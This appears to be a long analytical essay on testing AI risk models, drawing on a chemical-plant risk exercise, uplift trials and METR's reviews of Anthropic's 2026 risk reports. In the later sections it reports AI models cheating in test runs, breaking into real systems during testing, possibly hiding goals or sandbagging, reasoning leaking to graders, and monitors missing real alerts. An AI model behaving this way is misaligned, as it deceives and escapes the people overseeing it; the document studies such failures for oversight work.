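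A final figure can be right even when its inputs are wrong. Suppose a risk model assumes 100 criminal groups and a 2% chance that each attempt succeeds, when there are really 200 groups and the chance is 1%. The model's estimate of $400 million in damage a year would still be right. But police who trusted the model would expect the damage to fall by half if they arrested 50 groups, when it would fall by only a quarter.

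Intermediate predictions are often the quickest to check. The risk model implies that investigators will see about 100 attempts every three months with AI, compared with 50 before, and random variation would rarely be large enough to hide that difference. Expected successes over three months rise only from 0.5 to 2, so even if the model is right, there is a 14% chance of no successes.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

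Before comparing a risk model with events, one can check whether another competent team would have reached the same result. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes ASSURANCE, a European project in which seven teams separately assessed the same plant. The plant stored ammonia, a poisonous gas, for a fertiliser factory, and its largest tank held 15,000 tonnes. The teams came from organisations such as Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research institute TNO. They had the same documents, visited the site together and could question the staff.

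An earlier European exercise also used an ammonia store. Its aims, according to the EU's research database, CORDIS, included measuring the uncertainties and finding their sources.

Six of the seven teams in ASSURANCE estimated how often each of 11 accidents would happen. The seventh counted safety barriers instead. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for five of the accidents.

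| Accident | First estimates | After the teams agreed on common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in a 4-inch pipe near a tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes arose because teams interpreted the question differently. Their assumed lengths for the pipe that brings ammonia to the site ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. Only some included valves, and some ignored the hours when a pipe stood idle. Teams that used the same book of failure statistics picked different figures from it. Once everyone assumed 10 metres of pipe and the same hours of use, most of the spread disappeared.

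Common assumptions helped much less with the trucks. One team split a failure of the unloading arm into four causes but found published data for only one. Its guesses about the other three causes, which included a truck moving while still connected, made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call the result exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but the other teams may also have given too little weight to trucks moving while connected.

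Lauridsen and colleagues write that the remaining estimates mostly agreed to within a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck arm as the only exception. But their own figures show a second exception, the truck's tank, where the disagreement grew about twentyfold because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold in the second round.

The teams also disagreed about consequences. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank spilled it onto water ranged from 8% to 60%. For the least favourable weather they considered, their estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill one person in a hundred ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. For the largest tank, some teams took "catastrophic rupture" to mean the whole contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. When Lauridsen and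 colleagues graded the sources of uncertainty, they gave the definition of the scenario their highest grade.

These differences would matter to a town planner. If one of the smaller pressurised tanks ruptured, the zone of possible deaths would extend 570 metres from the plant by one team's figures and 3,800 metres by another's.

The six teams agreed much more closely on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. They were almost unanimous about the most likely ones and fully agreed on the least likely, which included the rupture of a truck's tank. The seventh team ranked that rupture among the most likely because it counted the few barriers against it without estimating how strong they were.

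Any developer could adopt this test by giving several teams the same AI model and the same precisely worded scenario. Seven panels like SaferAI's might cost about $70,000. If the panels disagreed, the developer would know that at least some of them were wrong, but they could also agree and all be wrong for the same reason.

Comparing a model's estimates with measurements is a better test than comparing different teams' estimates. ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* describes an exercise in which 21 groups used computer models of gas clouds to simulate ammonia releases. The organisers had data from field trials in the 1980s and 1990s in which researchers released real ammonia, so the groups could check one intermediate prediction, how the gas spreads, without waiting for an accident.

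### Ninefold or 81-fold

A threefold error is small by the standards of ASSURANCE, but a risk model with four factors can have an error of that size in each one, and the errors multiply.

Take the version of the worked example without AI, which puts the damage at $100 million a year. Suppose the analyst is 95% sure that each factor lies within three times of the figure used, in either direction. If the errors are independent, some factors will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. If they all have the same cause, they may all go the same way:

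Independent errors: 3^√4 = 3² = 9

Errors in the same direction: 3⁴ = 81

The first line assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. With independent errors, the analyst can be 95% sure that the damage is between about $11 million and $900 million a year. If the errors all go the same way, the range is $1.2 million to $8.1 billion.

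Better data on one factor would help less than people might expect. If police established the exact number of groups, the ninefold range would shrink to about 6.7-fold, and the 81-fold range to 27-fold. Finding out whether the errors share a cause may be more useful. Specialists who overrate criminals in general, for example, may overestimate how many there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much they steal.

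Some errors matter less in a comparison. If there are 300 groups instead of 100, the damage is $300 million without AI and $1.2 billion with it, but AI still multiplies it by four. The ASSURANCE teams may have agreed on rankings for a similar reason, since a team that rated every accident too high would still put them in the right order. A developer can therefore defend the fourfold increase more easily than the $400 million estimate, but a regulator needs the dollar figure to decide whether the damage is below a limit.

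Anthropic's August report calculates the risk from new biological weapons made by well-resourced groups. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that each such group makes an attempt at 1–10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%. It put the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for one group. Mowshowitz reports overall risk estimates from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times higher, which would fit about ten groups.

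The top of that range is 400 times the bottom because the top combines all the high input values and the bottom combines all the low ones. If the errors in the inputs were independent, the range would be roughly 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170.

Mowshowitz thinks the inputs are too low. If the groups include large countries that expect to succeed, he would put the chance of an attempt much higher, and he calls a 5–20% chance of use "crazy low". Historians could help estimate the chance of an attempt by counting the countries that have tried to make biological weapons. But the chance of success depends on how much AI helps, and past programmes did not have AI.

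### What banks and insurers can check

For 15 years, American banks followed a Federal Reserve letter on risk models known as SR 11-7. The letter asked for two kinds of test, "effective challenge" and outcomes analysis, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog. In effective challenge, people who didn't build the model look for its faults. They must know enough to criticise it and have enough influence to get it changed. Outcomes analysis means comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

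With value at risk, for example, a bank's losses should exceed a 95% estimate on 12 or 13 of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on 25, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because losses would exceed a correct estimate that often in less than one year in a thousand. So a year of data is enough for the bank to detect that losses exceed its estimate twice as often as they should.

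Three banking regulators withdrew the model risk guidance SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance still calls for independent challenge, validation and monitoring. But it is advisory, and RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as saying that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes, so it gives banks no method for testing the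 kind of system that AI developers assess.

A bank has reasons to test its risk models even if no regulator requires it, because a bad model can lose the bank money within months. But an AI developer may save money for years by underestimating the risk of an epidemic.

Insurers' hurricane models, for which Florida has standards, are a closer comparison because severe hurricanes are rare and the losses are very large. Modellers can test the models in stages by entering a past storm's track and comparing the predicted winds with weather stations' records, then comparing the predicted damage with insurance claims. A single storm can produce thousands of claims, so modellers can learn a lot about damage to houses from a few storms, but much less about how often the worst storms occur.

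The table compares hurricanes with two AI risks.

| What to test | Hurricane losses | AI-assisted break-ins | AI-assisted epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Weather records, building surveys | Police figures, trials of single attack steps | Trials of laboratory steps, the few past attacks |
| Structure | Reconstructions of past storms | Investigations of past attacks | Mostly expert criticism |
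| Intermediate predictions | Wind speeds, damage to each type of house | Numbers of attempts and successes | Whether novices complete a step, whether filters stop them |
| Final figure | Claims after each storm | Yearly losses, which victims may not report | No data |

For break-ins, the main obstacle to testing is poor records rather than too few events. Police, insurers and AI companies could collect better records. For an epidemic, nobody can observe the final figure until the disaster happens, so a developer can test only the estimates in the earlier rows.

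### Testing the experts

When experts supply an input, the organisers can first ask them questions whose answers the organisers already know. For example, each expert could give 20 ranges, each with a 90% chance of containing the true value. A well-calibrated expert would be right on about 18, and would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. The organisers could then give less weight to an expert who gets 11 right, or widen that person's ranges.

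Lauridsen and colleagues cite an early European exercise on system reliability as evidence that such a test is needed. Each team published an error range with its estimate, but these ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates. A reader who trusted any one team's range would therefore have been too confident.

This kind of test has a weakness when applied to AI, because an expert may know how many ransomware attacks police recorded last year and still have no idea how many there would be if every gang had a much better AI model. The organisers should therefore include questions about the near future, such as how many attacks of a certain type investigators will record in the next six months, and score the answers once the figures are known.

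### Trials with people

Researchers can also measure a success rate directly. In an uplift trial, they divide volunteers at random into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the AI model. If enough people take part, the difference between the groups' success rates shows how much the model helped.

In the worked example, AI raises the chance of a successful break-in from 1% to 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. Testing just one of the four steps, where the success rate rises from about 32% to 38%, would still take about 1,000 people in each group. With 50 in each group, researchers would probably find no clear effect even if AI doubled the success rate of the whole attack.

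A modest result for one step can also imply a large effect on the whole attack. Anthropic's August report cites a study of 2025 AI models that found "1.42x uplift". Mowshowitz doesn't find that figure very worrying, because he expects AI to speed up almost all mental work. He worries more about a tenfold effect, or about people doing things they previously couldn't do. That is reasonable if the figure measures speed, but if AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of four steps, the whole attack would be about four times as likely to succeed.

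Even a large trial tests volunteers, who may be less determined than terrorists and have less time. The AI model in the trial may also be out of date before the results appear. A developer would like to estimate the effect of the next AI model from its test score alone. That would require repeated trials with AI models of different abilities, to see whether uplift rises with the score.

Anthropic has tried to link a test score to an effect on its own research. Its CoBench test measures how often an AI model can find the cause of a technical problem that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scores about 85% could replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company could test this link by recording how much each new model speeds up its research and checking whether the gains rise with the scores.

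Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the test setting. He still thinks some findings are meaningful, and he sees strong evidence that today's AI systems aren't pursuing long-term goals beyond their assigned task.

Records of real misuse don't depend on an artificial setting. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people misused its AI models, and assesses how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each person's activity. Anthropic thinks the greater danger is that AI helps at every stage of a cyberattack, not just in writing the code that exploits a flaw. If that's right, it counts against risk models that assume AI raises the success rate of only one step. But Anthropic can describe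 only the people it noticed, and can't observe what they would have done without AI.

### Assumptions that failed in practice

Some inputs to a risk model describe the company itself, such as whether its filters are on. A company can check these at any time, without experts or trials. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of these inputs had been wrong.

Anthropic's February rating for biological weapons relied on the assumption that its filters were on for the contractors who rate and test its AI models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had unfiltered access between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Many of the outside firms that hired the contractors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker Anthropic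 worries about.

Anthropic then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people whose job was to attack the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

That is reassuring about the transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones the model missed. To estimate that, staff could read a random sample of the rest. If they read 3,000 exchanges and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1 in 1,000 was harmful. In 133 million exchanges, that could still mean about 133,000 harmful ones. Staff could also hide known harmful examples among the transcripts and count how many Sonnet 5 flagged.

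A test that took much less work could have revealed the gap at the start. Every day, an automatic program could try each route into the AI model by sending a request that the filters should block, and alert staff if an answer came back.

Anthropic had made similar mistakes in training. It tries to keep its models' written reasoning away from the system that grades them, because the models might otherwise learn to hide bad intentions. More than once, it believed it had removed almost every leak, then found others. For Mythos Preview, an AI model from earlier in 2026, it estimates that the reasoning leaked in 5.1% of the relevant training episodes. In another case, a filter meant to keep certain transcripts of AI misbehaviour out of the training data failed unnoticed for several generations of models.

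Several developers also assumed that AI models under test couldn't reach real systems. Three break-ins by Anthropic's AI models proved this wrong, but it is unclear how often the models had internet access. Mowshowitz says they had it 141,006 times, whereas a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, gives that figure as the number of test runs Anthropic reviewed. The break-in rate would be about 1 in 47,000 if all those runs had internet access, but 3 in 1,000 if, for example, only 1,000 did. Casar's office asked Anthropic which AI models and types of test the runs covered, and whether it can confirm that there were no other incidents.

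All these discoveries made the risk look worse than the company had thought. Part of the reason may be that safeguards that work better than expected don't cause incidents, so nobody investigates them. Even so, a developer that has repeatedly been too optimistic about its safeguards shouldn't assume that its remaining errors will cancel out. If they are in the same direction, the 81-fold range is more realistic than the ninefold one.

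Anthropic has measured some of its safeguards well. For example, it found that the filter on its monitoring alerts cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also discarded most of the real alerts. Although this result is unflattering, an analyst can use it directly in a risk model, which would be impossible if Anthropic had only called the monitoring "effective".

### What a quiet period shows

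The absence of a catastrophe so far, which developers often point out, is weak evidence about a rare event. After three years without a catastrophe, and with no other information, someone could be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below 63%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe under the same conditions.

A few years without a catastrophe do little to show which of two plausible estimates is right. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. Three years without one would lower the probability of the 1% estimate only from 50% to 49.3%.

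A quiet period is much better evidence against frequent harm than against rare harm. If the worked example is right and investigators would notice every successful break-in, the chance that they would see none in a year is about 1 in 3,000. Developers can therefore learn something from the absence of small incidents, if someone is looking for them.

If investigators notice only a quarter of successful break-ins, they will count about two a year when there are eight. Two is also the number the risk model gives for a world without AI. A developer that had promised to withdraw its estimate after a count of three or fewer would have an 86% chance of withdrawing a correct one. The developer should first estimate how many break-ins investigators miss, for example by asking a random sample of companies whether anyone has broken into their networks.

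Even if a developer detected every misuse, it would learn only about the people who had the opportunity. If none of Anthropic's 50,000 contractors misused its AI models, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 people like them would do so. In a service with 100 million users, that could still mean up to about 6,000 people. The contractors had also taken a job and may not have known that the filters were off, whereas a terrorist group that knew might have applied for the work for that reason.

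## Who reviews a risk model, and with what access

Outsiders can't run most tests of a risk model by themselves because the developer holds the data, including records of its filters, transcripts of its AI models' behaviour and forecasts by its staff. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer also decides how much of this data a reviewer sees and what the reviewer may publish.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and described its access and terms each time. The table shows five of these reviews.

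| Published | Subject | What METR saw | METR's verdict on the risk | Anthropic's control over the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, one staff interview | Very low, as Anthropic claimed | Check for confidential material; no changes |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers | Very low but not negligible, as Anthropic claimed | Veto and redaction; METR reworded one point |
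| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, written answers | Very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate | Veto and redaction; neither used |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Internal version of the report only | Low, with doubts about the method | Veto and redaction; neither used |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Private version of the report, internal data, staff interviews | Low, but the AI models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold | Redaction of non-public information |

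### How METR grades an argument

In its first three reviews, METR graded the main claims on three criteria. Adequacy of information means the company explains its evidence clearly and leaves no ambiguity that it could easily resolve by sharing more. Analytical rigour means the reasoning supports the claim and the company is no more confident than its evidence allows. Agreement means METR itself believes the claim, whether because of the report's evidence or for another reason.

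METR uses three grades for information and rigour. A claim is "sufficient" if METR found only minor issues or none. A "significant" issue (called "non-critical" in 2025) makes the claim less certain but does not overturn the report's main conclusion. A "critical" issue makes METR disagree with that conclusion. METR has so far rated its agreement as "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain".

METR grades agreement with a claim separately from the quality of the argument because a company can reach the right answer with a bad argument. Suppose the developer in the worked example claims that AI raises the success rate of break-ins to no more than 2%, and its only evidence is an afternoon's discussion among its staff. A reviewer who has police figures showing 1.5% would agree with the claim but mark down the argument. The developer would then know it needs better evidence before making the same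 claim about its next AI model.

### Ten weeks, then three

METR began work on the pilot sabotage report on 20 August 2025 and published its review on 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft review by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team, and sample data from its tests of Claude Opus 4. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on. For example, it asked the company to confirm that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

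To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's account and the checklist. One interview is a weak check. If one in five knowledgeable employees would have contradicted an answer, a single interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, compared with about 11% for ten interviews.

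METR's written questions had more effect. Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the AI model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

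METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests might miss some kinds of misaligned reasoning, but it thought this was unlikely to matter in an AI model with such limited abilities. METR had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust, including estimates of how much the company had scaled up the computation behind Opus 4. A developer trying to game such a review could probably have succeeded.

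METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, took about three weeks. METR received the report on 11 February 2026 and submitted its review for Anthropic's publication check on 4 March. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with the "very low but not negligible" rating but found significant issues in the reasoning behind it. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests. In its own tests, METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't tested the two in exactly the same way. It also thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities.

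METR wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, but that record is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

In a private answer to METR's reviewers, Anthropic said that an experiment in its report had methodological problems and had probably overstated the AI model's skill at a worrying task. METR became slightly less concerned about that skill, but also slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

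Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review. METR then wrote a second version of the review without 2 of the significant issues and 6 of the minor ones. It published both versions and advised readers to use the first, which assessed the report as Anthropic had originally written it. Publishing both let readers see which problems the company had needed help to fix. In 2025, METR had published only its review of the final text, with a count of the earlier issues.

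### Sixteen people and one question

In March METR had already objected that Anthropic relied on a small survey of 16 employees to show the limits of Opus 4.6. The same survey was the main evidence in another part of Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk from automated research as very low. This is the risk that an AI model able to do research by itself could speed up dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of the company's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show it was incapable, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

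METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines that survey closely. METR started the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. Anthropic privately gave METR the survey questions.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 1 in 1,000. Even if 16 employees all gave that answer, their average estimate could be anywhere from zero to just under 50%.

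Five of the 16 people at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and later explained that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the AI model's abilities after reflecting.

Asking respondents what they meant is reasonable, but Anthropic asked only those whose answers implied more risk. If three respondents misread the question and answered too high, and three others answered too low, contacting only the first three would correct the overestimates of the AI model's capabilities and leave the underestimates. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

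One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it counted the missing answer as a no when it reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR more accurately reported that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

The survey's wording may also have led staff to give lower answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and its opening line said Anthropic would use the answers to help rule that level in or out. A label above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work, because of randomised trials it had run on how AI affects software developers' productivity.

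Sixteen people is also a small sample. If a tenth of Anthropic's researchers had found out how to make the AI model do the job, there would be an almost one-in-five chance that a random sample of 16 included none of them.

METR also objected to the reasoning that followed the survey. Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. It had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that automation would reach AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence.

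METR agreed with the report's "very low" rating but wrote that the evidence in the report was "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on that evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research.

METR's grades obscure that verdict. An issue is critical only if it makes METR disagree with the main conclusion, and METR had outside reasons to agree, so the report's argument could have been much weaker without any issue being graded critical. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the company hadn't supplied enough. In the summary table, the "very low" rating has "significant issue(s)" under rigour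 and "agree" under agreement. Someone who reads only the agreement column will think the argument passed. METR could prevent this by adding a grade for whether the report's own evidence is enough to support its conclusion.

The outside evidence is also of limited use for the company's own decisions. Anthropic couldn't have known before releasing Opus 4.6 how months of public use would turn out, and it won't know this before releasing its next model either.

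METR's recommendations were easy to carry out. It suggested adding a survey answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people give any percentage, surveying more staff, and using neutral wording. It also suggested tracking signs that might appear earlier, such as how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms use computing power. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary of the survey, and dropped that issue from a second version of its review.

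### More access and more redactions

METR published separate reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers with only that access can find gaps in an argument but can't check whether the underlying data are right. Mowshowitz summarized their verdict in a heading, writing that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

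For the section on automated research, METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The data included test scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the AI models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and it concluded that the public version of the August report understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating.

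METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's AI models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures and describes METR's use of informal staff polls, in which employees with access to the most capable internal AI model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Productivity and progress differ, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 shows how misleading it would be to estimate the pace of progress from such polls alone.

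Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give other companies a roadmap and so increase the risks METR worries about. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic did let METR publish the unwelcome conclusion that the August report had understated the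 acceleration. The company also had a commercial reason for secrecy, which McCandlish acknowledged, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

In 2025 METR had judged Anthropic's redactions by their extent, the reasons given for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether they affected METR's disagreements. It found those redactions small and reasonable. The redactions in November were a bigger problem because METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements. Readers can reasonably trust a competent reviewer to report clear-cut evidence, but when experts could interpret the evidence differently, readers need either the evidence itself or a second team with the same access.

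### Other ways to organise a review

A reviewer who starts from a company's argument tends to stay within the company's list of scenarios. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) started instead from METR's own question of whether AI agents inside a company might begin operating without the company's permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR looked at what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

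The four companies let METR test internal AI models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence for release. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the published report.

METR asked all four companies the same question, so none could choose a more convenient one. But METR had to cover all four in a pilot exercise with a one-month window. Participation was also voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could have declined.

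People who work only from public documents don't need a company's permission, so Anthropic had no veto over Mowshowitz's criticism of the August report. But he had to assume that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". An outsider in his position would miss part of what happened in the survey of 16 employees. Anthropic disclosed that five respondents at first gave higher answers, but METR learned only through private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered.

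A company's own reviewers can get better access than any outsider. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot sabotage report, and Bowman and colleagues released that review alongside METR's. But internal reviewers depend on the company for their jobs. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and said publicly that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI felt "forced to fire three of its safety researchers" in the same week.

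These dismissals illustrate a limit of internal review, because the company under review can end a reviewer's income and access on the same day. They don't by themselves show that OpenAI punished anyone for a safety finding, since a company can have legitimate reasons to dismiss a researcher.

Anthropic has tried to give outside reviewers the access its own staff have while keeping them independent. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October 2026 the company announced it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact limited categories only, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of how it builds its AI models.

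Under these terms, Anthropic can't block an unwelcome verdict, and METR's staff can look for problems without first knowing which document to request. McCandlish describes the November assessment as separate work that began earlier, so its heavy redactions don't show how Anthropic will apply the narrower terms.

Earthquake specialists bring reviewers in earlier. In the 1990s the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) wrote guidelines for estimating how often strong shaking will hit a site such as a nuclear plant. In the most demanding studies under these guidelines, a participatory peer review panel follows the work from the plan to the final report. Its members attend the workshops where specialists argue about the data, and they comment while the analysts can still revise their work. They judge the technical work and whether the analysts have considered the full range of defensible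 views.

A panel of this kind could have read Anthropic's survey before it went out, and a member who noticed that the lowest answer option was "<50%" could have had it changed in minutes. METR saw the questions only after staff had answered them, when it could do little except recommend a better survey next time.

Reviewers who help shape a study may become reluctant to criticise it. METR's embedded staff could face the same problem after months of sharing an office with the people they assess. One remedy would be to rotate the embedded staff and have a team that took no part in the work review the final document.

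### Who pays and who can block a review

Nuclear plant owners arrange their own peer reviews, and under Illinois law AI developers will pay their auditors. METR, by contrast, is funded by donors and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL. AI companies do give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure and sell model use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations.

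METR has no fee to lose if it annoys a company, but it could lose its access. Access may matter more than money, because a group that reviews unreleased AI models needs it to do its work and can't get the same data elsewhere. A law that gave qualified reviewers a right of access would largely remove this pressure.

A veto can mislead readers whether or not the company uses it. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the two that disagree with its risk rating, the public sees eight reviews that all agree. Anthropic reduced this danger in the March and May reviews by letting METR speak publicly about its work throughout, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared. But reviewers may also soften their criticism to avoid a veto. METR said in 2025 that Anthropic's publication check had not changed its conclusions or tone, but readers can't verify this.

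METR wanted to remove the veto, and wrote in both March and May that it aimed to limit Anthropic's control to redactions. The embedded staff now have terms that limit Anthropic's control in this way. But Anthropic has made no binding promise to keep inviting reviewers. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic says in its safety policy only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public external review of its risk reports.

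### Six people and millions of transcripts

An independent reviewer can still lack the necessary knowledge or time. Nuclear peer reviewers must have done the kind of analysis they judge. METR meets a similar standard for automated research, since it measures the length of tasks AI models can complete and has run trials with software developers. But it acknowledged in May that it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, and it did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

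Anthropic later discovered that its biological-weapons filters had been off for contractors, which undermined one of the ratings in the sections METR had not reviewed. METR might have missed the gap even if it had reviewed those sections, but a reader who saw that METR had "reviewed the risk report" could easily have assumed that it had checked every rating.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports two security specialists' views of the arrangement. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes it but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six embedded people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks Anthropic should add evaluators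 as its AI models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents shows the scale of Krell's concern. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer attention. Claude then read the flagged transcripts. Six people each reading one a minute for eight hours a day would have needed nearly 3,200 working days, or about 13 years.

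Reviewers will also have to read samples of the transcripts or use AI to check them. An AI model from the company under review may miss the same things as the model that produced the transcripts. Reviewers could follow the advice METR gave Anthropic in March, which was to use several different AI models for important checks of this kind and have people verify the results.

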